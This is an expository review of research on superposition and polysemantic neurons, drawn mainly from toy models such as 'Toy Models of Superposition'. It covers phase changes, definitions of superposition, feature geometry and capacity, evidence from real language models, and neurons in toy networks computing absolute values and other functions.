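In the theoretical diagram, the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly. When the features are equally important, it switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1] as the density drops below 4/7. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at that point, but its slope jumps from about 0.05 to 0.38. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The trained networks showed broadly the same regions.

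Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements for a network with three features and two dimensions. The network can drop the extra feature or one of the other two. It can also keep all three, and either put the extra feature in the same dimension as one of the others or give it its own dimension and have the other two share one. The diagrams again showed distinct regions. The theoretical version left out arrangements in which all three features share the plane, so it couldn't determine which arrangement is best overall.

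### McGrath's exact solution

Comparing a few chosen arrangements could miss a better one. In a comment published with the toy-models paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss for every possible pair of weights in the two-feature network without a bias. He treated the zeros in the data separately from the active values and removed the ReLU from the formula by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive.

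The solution included a third way of using the dimension. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are both about 0.71, with the same sign. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the network can't distinguish them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

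This regime seems to depend on leaving out the bias, at least when the two features are equally important. With a bias, the network can drop one feature and output its mean value instead, for a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Outputting (x_1 + x_2)/2 for both features gives exactly the same loss. Without a bias, the network can't output a constant, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3. Averaging the two features then gives a lower loss than dropping one, and above a density of 4/7 it also gives a lower loss than the pair [1, −1].

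McGrath also found that one transition is gradual, because the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. This explains a blurry area in the trained phase diagram near the point where the three regions meet. But the change from antipodal to confused features appears to be abrupt. So the phase change is real in part of the diagram, though the borders in the theoretical version are sharp partly because it compares only three fixed arrangements.

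Some settings had two minima, and the better one could be harder to reach in training. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a diagram of trained networks shows where training ended up, which isn't necessarily the best solution.

### Testing the formal definition

The formal definition of superposition in "Toy Models of Superposition", that WᵀW is not invertible, doesn't work for the paper's own experiments if taken literally. WᵀW is an n × n matrix, where n is the number of features, but its rank is at most m, the number of hidden dimensions, so it can't be invertible when n is greater than m. A linear model that keeps five perpendicular features and drops the other 15 would therefore count as having superposition.

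The definition must apply only to the features the network represents. For W = [1, 0], removing the dropped feature leaves a table with the single entry 1, which is invertible, so there is no superposition. For W = [1, −1], both features remain and the table is not invertible, so there is superposition. This matches how Elhage and colleagues describe their results.

The corrected definition needs a rule for which features count as represented. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used a continuous count, r = (Σ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ‖W_i‖⁴. If k vectors have the same nonzero length and the rest are zero, r equals k. Under this measure, superposition means r is greater than m.

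Length alone doesn't establish that a network can tell features apart, though, as McGrath's confused features show. Both vectors have length 0.71, so under either rule, both features count as represented in one dimension. But the network outputs the average of the two features for each and recovers only half of each feature's variance.

Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues that avoids this problem. It requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. At a density of 0.1, the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance from the antipodal pair, so the pair passes a 90% threshold that the confused features fail. Overlapping features can also meet this definition when there are enough dimensions for all of them, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions still requires counting the recoverable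 features.

How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues show that no linear read-out can recover more than half the variance of either feature in an antipodal pair, however sparse the features are. A researcher who tests a layer with a linear probe (a simple classifier or predictor trained on its activations) could therefore conclude that a feature is poorly represented even though a ReLU would recover it almost perfectly.

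### Replications and larger networks

Other researchers quickly reproduced the basic results. Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had replicated all the plots in the sections on the basic runs and the phase diagrams. McGrath replicated the same sections, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic runs "with very little fuss". These comments appeared with Elhage and colleagues' original paper in September 2022. The later version added replications by Spencer Becker-Kahn, Marius Hobbhahn, and a group led by Adam Jermyn.

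The replications in the original paper used new code written from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code probably doesn't explain the results. In one of them, Redwood found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the phase boundaries don't hold for neural networks in general.

In a more recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions appeared to use superposition because they hadn't trained for long enough. Every feature could have had its own dimension, but about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. At the higher sparsity, a feature is active in only one example out of a hundred, so learning to separate it takes longer. A network with room for every feature is a useful control against mistaking too little training for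 superposition.

Guo and colleagues studied much larger versions of the model, with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. At small widths, the trained network gave some of these identical features substantial vectors and the rest vectors near zero. As the width grew, the network represented more features, until it represented all of them. There was superposition throughout, since the number of represented features always exceeded the width.

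The fraction of features that these networks represented rose continuously to 100% as width increased. Each feature could still have switched abruptly from dropped to represented, because many features switching at different widths can produce a smooth total. The width needed to represent every feature grew with the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor, so it depended only weakly on the total number of features.

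### Do real language models do this?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had only indirect evidence for superposition in real networks. They noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are also extremely polysemantic, which fits the toy model if those neurons distinguish rare meanings of a token, such as "die" in English and in German. They also argued that large language models store information about even little-known people, and presumably about more people than the models have neurons.

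These observations are weak evidence because the researchers already knew about them, and polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. For example, Shi and colleagues describe research in which random starting weights led the same neuron to represent several features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports a more direct search in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. There are far too many common phrases for each to have its own neuron. Such phrases are good candidates for superposition because only one two-token phrase can end at each position, which means their features are never active at the same position.

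The search covered 21 phrases and found many neurons that seemed to detect individual phrases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". One of these neurons can't identify a phrase on its own, but several together can. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

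The weights gave further support. In an idealised model of this mechanism, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases to suppress interference, much as the toy networks used negative biases. The researchers found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to one general property, such as French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by an average of 8%. This mixture resembles the toy model, in which important features keep their own dimensions and rare ones share dimensions.

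This is good evidence that early layers spread some features over several polysemantic neurons and read them from the sum. The researchers called it the first example of neuron superposition in real language models. But they examined only 21 phrases, which is not enough to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They also warned that a group of neurons can predict a feature without superposition. For example, a model might identify a living female footballer by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football", each with a single meaning.

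Liu and colleagues studied superposition through scaling laws, which describe the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They modified the toy model so that some features were more common than others, and used weight decay to control how much superposition it developed. With little superposition, the loss depended on how much of the data involved features the network had dropped. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, over a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss.

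The average squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is 1/m, and a large set of vectors can't have a much smaller average. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should therefore fall in proportion to 1/m.

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the corresponding row of the unembedding matrix as its vector. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors roughly followed 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

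The unembedding fits more vectors than dimensions, since over fifty thousand tokens share a few thousand dimensions. But the model's designers create this shortage by choosing the vocabulary, and tokens aren't the abstract features that interpretability researchers hope to find in the middle layers. Random vectors would also have overlaps of 1/m, so we can infer little from that measurement about what the model learned in training.

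The exponent is more interesting, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because wider models usually also have more layers, which reduce the loss in other ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't solve their toy model rigorously and couldn't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism unproven.

A direct count of the features in a middle layer would be more conclusive. Guo and colleagues point to methods that have extracted millions of feature directions from language models. But researchers choose in advance how many directions such a method may learn, so a large number isn't by itself a count of the features the model represents. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved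 from their random starting points. Some concepts in language models span several dimensions or lie along curves, which makes it even harder to decide what counts as one feature.

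## Fractions of a dimension: geometry and capacity

The phase diagrams covered networks with two or three features, which can share a dimension in only a few ways. To study sharing on a larger scale, Elhage and colleagues trained the same ReLU-output network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, giving every feature the same importance and sparsity.

### Plateaus and fractions

"Toy Models of Superposition" varied the sparsity of the features and estimated how many each trained network represented. Represented features have vectors of length about 1 and the rest have vectors of length near 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing the network's 30 hidden dimensions by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

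As features became rarer, this average had plateaus at 1 and 1/2 rather than falling smoothly. On the lower plateau, which covered a wide range of sparsities, the features formed antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features. The sizes chosen for the experiment had little effect on the average. Doubling the hidden dimensions doubled the number of represented features, and the total number of features hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions.

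An average can hide differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. D_i is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, and 0 for a dropped feature.

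In a triangle, for example, three vectors of length 1 point 120 degrees apart, and any two have a dot product of −1/2. The denominator of D_i is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so D_i is 2/3.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
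| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in their trained networks, the points clustered at these fractions. They also clustered at 3/8, the value for eight features in three dimensions arranged as a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. The researchers compared these forms of superposition to the different crystal structures of ice.

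### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on the surface of a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another. If the network has no bias and represents a fixed number of features with vectors of length 1, the loss on inputs with one active feature depends on the vectors' directions only through interference. Minimising that loss therefore means spreading points over a sphere.

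Electrons repel each other at any distance, whereas ReLU removes all interference between vectors that are at least 90 degrees apart. This difference helps explain the plateau at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m antipodal pairs reach that limit. Triangles and tetrahedra also avoid positive interference, but they fit fewer features into each dimension.

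Some positive interference is unavoidable with more than two features per dimension. Neighbouring features in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature of strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.31 in each neighbour's read-out. The trained networks reduced this signal with a slight negative bias and compensated for the bias with longer vectors.

Even an arrangement without positive interference can fail when several features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that when three feature vectors form a triangle, ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel. The hidden vector is then zero, as it would be for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

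The hidden space had 30 dimensions, yet the shapes in it occupied only one, two or three. The triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five points in three dimensions, suggests why. If its five features shared the space equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead found three features at 2/3, which form a triangle, and two at 1/2, which form an antipodal pair. The pair is perpendicular to the triangle, so the two parts don't interfere. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, instead of seven at 3/7.

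Geometers call such a combination a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggested that solutions in higher dimensions often split into small perpendicular blocks in the same way. Splitting limits how many features can interfere with any one feature, which is useful when several are active and their interference adds up.

### Why the fractions add up

The dimensionalities in a triangle add up to 2, and those in a triangular bipyramid add up to 3. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the total equalled the number of hidden dimensions whenever features were "packed efficiently", but they gave no proof. In a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the pattern using leverage scores, a standard tool in numerical linear algebra:

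τ_i = max over unit vectors x of (W_i · x)² / Σ_j (W_j · x)²

For any direction x, the ratio is feature i's share of the sum of all features' squared dot products with x. The feature's leverage score is its largest share in any direction. The scores of all features add up to the rank of W, the number of dimensions the feature vectors span.

D_i is the same ratio calculated along the feature's own direction, so it can't exceed the leverage score, and the D_i can't sum to more than the number of hidden dimensions. If the vectors are spread evenly, the denominator is the same in every direction. A feature's share is then largest along its own vector, so D_i equals its leverage score and the sum equals the number of hidden dimensions.

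The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are not spread evenly. Each has a D_i of 1/1.36, or about 0.74, so the total is only 1.47 although they span two dimensions. Both leverage scores are 1, because each vector has a component perpendicular to the other and no other vector shares that direction. The shortfall in D_i measures how inefficiently the vectors use the space.

### Unequal and correlated features

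Real features are unlikely to be equally common. To see how differences in frequency distort the shapes, Elhage and colleagues started with five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, which formed a regular pentagon. They then changed how often one feature was active. The other vectors moved away from it when it was more common and closer when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the network no longer represented the fifth feature.

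The switch happened where the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that depend on one another. Correlated features became active only together, though with independent strengths, while at most one of a set of anticorrelated features could be active at a time. With two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks placed correlated partners at right angles and anticorrelated partners in opposite directions.

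The reason is clearest when two features must share a single dimension. Giving them opposite directions causes no error if they are never active together. If they only activate together, with probability p and strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, opposite directions give an expected squared error of p/3, slightly worse than dropping one feature and outputting its average. Giving both features the same direction and outputting the average of their strengths reduces the error to p/12.

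That last solution merges the two features into their principal component, which captures their shared variation and loses the difference between them. Elhage and colleagues observed this with three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the six feature vectors formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one by one, and all three had merged by about 25%. Above about 50%, the solution matched principal component analysis.

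In a larger network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, and all the overlap was between the sets. If real networks do this, a researcher studying a narrow kind of text might find little superposition among the features active there, even if the network as a whole has a lot of it.

These results also mean that the same unrelated features may share a neuron in every network, because correlations in the data influence the groupings. A researcher therefore can't reliably identify polysemantic neurons by training several networks and checking which combinations of features fail to recur, as they could if the groupings were random.

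### Capacity as a budget

Redwood Research published its own analysis in October 2022. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the hidden dimensions as a budget to be divided among features. They defined a feature's capacity as:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

C_i equals D_i, because multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ‖W_i‖² gives C_i. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions. In an appendix, they considered an alternative definition of capacity equivalent to the leverage score.

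Capacity describes how vectors are arranged, but not how well a network recovers the features. McGrath's confused features have a capacity of 1/2 each, and so do the features in an antipodal pair, because squaring the dot products removes the sign that distinguishes the two cases.

The network that Scherlis and colleagues studied performs a calculation instead of reconstructing its input. Its target is a single number, y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and it has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. If one neuron handles two features with weights of 1, it outputs:

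(x_1 + x_2)² = x_1² + x_2² + 2x_1x_2

The last term is an error, but it is zero unless both features are active. Sparsity therefore makes sharing cheaper here too.

In this network, giving a feature more capacity always reduces the loss, so the best solution uses the whole budget. If two features each have part of a dimension and a little more capacity would help one more than the other, moving some capacity to that feature reduces the loss. At the optimum, every partly represented feature must therefore gain equally from a little more capacity. Many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1 because a feature gets a full dimension if it would gain more than this common amount even at a capacity of 1, and nothing if it would gain less even at a capacity of 0.

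Sharing also requires diminishing returns: each increase in a feature's capacity must help less than the last. If returns increase, concentrating capacity on a few features is better. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, Scherlis and colleagues proved that returns diminish only when the kurtosis k is above 3. Features with importance above some level λ then get a dimension each, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share.

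A feature that is active with probability p, with values spread evenly on both sides of zero, has a kurtosis k of 1.8/p. Sharing therefore begins when p falls below 0.6. When p is 0.1, k is 18, and features share if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of λ. When p is 0.01, the lower limit drops to about 1%. The threshold of 0.6 is close to the 4/7 found for two equally important features in the reconstruction task, but the tasks differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

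Sparsity matters in this model only because it raises kurtosis. A feature that is never exactly zero but occasionally takes extreme values could also have a kurtosis above 3, so sparsity isn't necessary for superposition.

### Large blocks and small ones

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out every arrangement that uses the full capacity of a space. The features must form blocks in perpendicular subspaces, and the vectors within each block must be spread evenly. The feature capacities in a block add up to the block's number of dimensions. The triangle and the antipodal pair in a bipyramid are two such blocks, so the polytopes (shapes such as polygons and polyhedra) found by Elhage and colleagues are special cases of this structure.

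However, the theorem allows blocks of any size. The squaring network put all its shared features into one large block, while the reconstruction network formed many small ones. In a large block, the network can divide capacity among the features in any proportion, but a feature's capacity then fixes the length of its vector relative to the others. With small blocks, the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale the vectors in each block separately. Scherlis and colleagues suggested that being able to scale blocks separately is more useful for reconstruction.

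Block size affects how easy a network could be to interpret. If features form antipodal pairs, a rotation can give each pair its own axis, so that each neuron responds to only two features. No rotation can do this for a large block, where each neuron will generally respond to many features.

The activation function matters too. Scherlis and colleagues produced phase diagrams for both networks with squaring, ReLU and GeLU activations, embedding six features in three or five dimensions. Their own network showed the same general pattern each time: features went abruptly from dropped to fully represented at low kurtosis, and there was a region where they shared dimensions at high kurtosis. But they also changed the activation function in the target, so the network always had neurons suited to its task.

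The diagrams for the reconstruction network varied more, as expected, because its target stays the same while the output function determines which errors the network can remove. ReLU turns a false signal of −1 into 0, but squaring turns it into 1. The reconstruction network also had a large region where capacity stayed near 1/2, as it would in antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature that was orders of magnitude more important than the others could share its dimension. Whether important features get their own dimensions therefore depends on the task and on how crowded the space is.

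### Do the shapes appear elsewhere?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less certain that the shapes would. In a later comment, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah reported that the shapes were cleaner when there were more features to fit into the space and training lasted longer.

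Later work supports the claim that these networks use their space efficiently. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 versions of the toy model with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In every model, the features' dimensionalities added up to approximately the number of dimensions, with slightly larger shortfalls at high sparsity. The paper also proves that a network reaching the limit exactly must consist of evenly spread, perpendicular blocks, which is essentially the 2022 result.

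Efficient packing doesn't determine the shapes, though. A cube and a suitably proportioned square antiprism both spread eight vectors evenly in three dimensions, so both give each feature a dimensionality of 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues note that even spreading and the number of features determine the shape only for simplices, such as antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. They confirmed efficient packing only in toy models.

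*The Persian Rug* (2024) describes networks in which the individual angles hardly matter. Its model uses separate matrices for compression and reconstruction and has up to 8,192 features, all equally common and important. In the largest networks, each feature received small amounts of interference from so many others that the total behaved like Gaussian noise, and no small group of features dominated. Performance depended on three numbers: the strength of each feature's own signal, the bias and the typical size of the interference. Artificial weights with the best values for these numbers matched the trained networks' loss, although their detailed pattern was completely different.

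This is hard to reconcile with small polytopes as a general rule, because in an antipodal pair all of a feature's interference comes from its one partner. It looks more like the single large block that Scherlis and colleagues described.

Realistic correlations change the geometry further. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the ReLU-output network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. The words are known features, but their correlations come from real language. The vectors for related words clustered together, and those for the months of the year lay in a circle.

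Interference is useful in such a network. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a positive dot product between their vectors helps the network reconstruct one when the other is present. Letting the vectors overlap also requires smaller weights than giving every word a nearly separate direction. The clusters were clearest with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay.

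Prieto and colleagues argue that this geometry matches language models better than regular polytopes do, since other researchers have found clusters of related features and a circle of months there. The match shows that word statistics can produce such shapes, but not that they do so in a language model, which learns to predict text rather than reconstruct lists of words.

The same network can also show both kinds of geometry at different sizes. In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, Prieto and colleagues found that the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own.

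## Toy models with neurons: alignment and computation

The toy networks described so far compress their features into a hidden vector whose axes have no special status. If O is a rotation matrix, replacing W with OW rotates every feature direction. But OᵀO is the identity matrix, so

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

Rotating the basic model's hidden space doesn't change its output, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), because the output depends on W only through WᵀW. The same symmetry argument applies to the residual stream. For example, rotating two antipodal pairs from the axes to the diagonals makes each coordinate respond to four features instead of two, but every output stays the same. We therefore can't use the basic model to learn when neurons become polysemantic.

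### A ReLU in the hidden layer

To create neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the basic model, one dimension can hold two features with weights of 1 and −1. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer rules out this simplest kind of sharing, because the ReLU turns the second feature's −1 into 0 and the neuron doesn't respond to that feature. Features can still share neurons, but only by using combinations of neurons.

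The researchers trained networks with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 25% less important than the one before. These small networks were hard to train, so for each network shown, the researchers trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Density p | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons hold 3 features |
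| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons hold 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons hold 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons hold 8 features |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 neurons hold 10 features |

The shared neurons mostly form simple codes, though the code at a density of 0.15 had no simple explanation. In the second row, the three features lie along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After ReLU, the first activates both neurons and each of the others activates only one. In the fifth row, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature activates three of the other four neurons, and each unimportant feature activates one, which gives four codes of each kind. In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

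Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore occur in the same network, and changing sparsity alone can change the proportion of each. The table shows the best of many solutions, but Elhage and colleagues said that typical solutions were often similar.

A serious defect of the model is that its task doesn't need the hidden ReLU. Copying the input is a linear task, so the ReLU only restricts how the network can store information, and the trained networks learn to avoid this restriction. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 1 has the value 1 + x₁ − x₂. This is never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change it, and the output bias can subtract the 1. When the researchers allowed hidden biases, the networks made all of them positive in this way. Without hidden biases, networks with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many inputs. The researchers used only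 ten features partly to avoid this.

### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that requires the hidden ReLU. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each one. Two neurons can do this for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. The network has separate input and output weights:

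h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution, with a positive and a negative neuron for each feature. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features if they did not share neurons. Importance fell by 20% from each feature to the next.

At densities of 1.0 and 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. At 0.1, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a few were highly polysemantic and represented low-importance features. There were more of these at 0.01, and they became more mixed at 0.003. At 0.001, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

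At intermediate densities, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weak activations would come from a much wider mix of features. *Softmax Linear Units* had already reported this pattern in language models. The resemblance is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the toy model had predicted the pattern before it was observed.

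The experiment also doesn't measure how much extra computation the networks gained by sharing neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsities aren't comparable. A better test would compare each network, on the same data, with one that handles 20 features perfectly and ignores the rest.

### Uneven sharing

Elhage and colleagues worked out how features shared neurons in one network with only a little superposition. Most neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way, but two pairs followed a pattern the researchers called asymmetric superposition.

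Suppose one neuron handles the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(a − b) and adds the result to both outputs. If a = 1 and b is absent, both outputs are 1, so b receives a false signal of 1. If b = −1 and a is absent, a receives the same false signal.

The trained network used unequal weights, for example 2 and −1/2 going in, and 1/2 and 2 coming out. The neuron then computes ReLU(2a − b/2):

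- If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron's value is 2. It contributes 1 to the output for a, which is correct, and 4 to the output for b, which should be 0.
- If a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron's value is 1/2. It contributes 1 to the output for b, which is correct, and only 1/4 to the output for a.

The unequal weights reduce b's interference with a, but make a's interference with b four times worse. A second neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting the output for b when a is positive. If it contributes an illustrative −5 when a = 1, the total for b is 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct answer of 0. The inhibition causes an error when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, the first neuron contributes 5 to b and the second cancels it, so the network outputs 0 for b even though b is active. This rarely matters when the features are sparse.

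The pattern explains most of the unusual weights in this network. Elhage and colleagues thought the rest acted as small biases that applied only on some inputs.

### Choosing a cleaner solution

In both models, neurons are polysemantic when there are too few of them and features are sparse. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons separately. Their data had 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover them using one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear output layer. Unlike the absolute-value network, this one received its features already in superposition.

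They presented each feature alone at full strength and added up each neuron's responses. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Higher learning rates gave more of them. At the highest, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. Monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, while polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested a way to steer training:

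1. Lower every starting bias by 1, so that at first no neuron fires.
2. Apply weight decay to the biases alone, shrinking them until neurons start to fire and learn.
3. Switch off the decay for the second half of training, so that the final network minimises the original loss.

This produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested. It did about as well as the best run with an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the total size of the network's activations.

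Jermyn and colleagues found that the effect of monosemanticity on loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, there was no visible difference in loss between the more monosemantic networks and ordinarily trained ones. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. Adding neurons reduced the loss until there was about one per feature. Beyond that, it mainly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Extra neurons also need more computation, and removing connections at random to reduce it raised the loss too much.

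Some features benefited from a second neuron. A weak signal is probably interference, so the best the network can do with one neuron is output zero below a threshold and follow a straight line above it. A second neuron adds another bend, so the output can rise steeply at first and then follow strong signals closely.

Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons. There were 65 when the compressed input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together, these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised every output slightly in proportion to its feature's strength. They were polysemantic because this function involved every feature. A linear function of a 64-dimensional input can use at most 64 independent directions, so more neurons would add nothing. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain the one or two extra neurons.

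The method left most features without monosemantic neurons once the average number of active features approached the number of input dimensions. In a version of the task that required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them reliably required slower bias decay or a higher learning rate in addition to negative initial biases. The researchers never worked out what their most polysemantic networks were doing.

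### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggested that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons. This can't be the only cause, since in their own runs, networks with two neurons per feature often became polysemantic.

Random starting weights can make the same neuron the best early match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens the overlap. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They found that regularization and noise in the neurons can both produce it.

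The case with an L1 penalty is simple enough to calculate. The network is like the basic toy model, but with at least as many dimensions as features. The penalty gives the network a privileged basis, because it is larger when a feature is spread over several coordinates than when it is on one. Each feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron that had the largest weight for it at the start.

With n features and m neurons, any two features start with the same best neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, their weights on that neuron have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes one of them away. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates the features. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that is about 64 polysemantic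 neurons in a network of 256 neurons and about 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

The calculation assumes that only one feature is active at a time. Real networks may have fewer such neurons, because training favors separating features that are often active together.

Elhage and colleagues had proposed the same L1 penalty as an easy way to remove superposition from toy models, though it raises the loss. But in a network with more than enough neurons for its features, the penalty can leave two features on one neuron while other neurons represent none.

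### A misleading case of computation in superposition

Computation in superposition means using a layer to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network that seemed to do this. It had 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and it performed better than a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. They called this compressed computation and suspected that it might be subtly different from computation in superposition, because their solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity.

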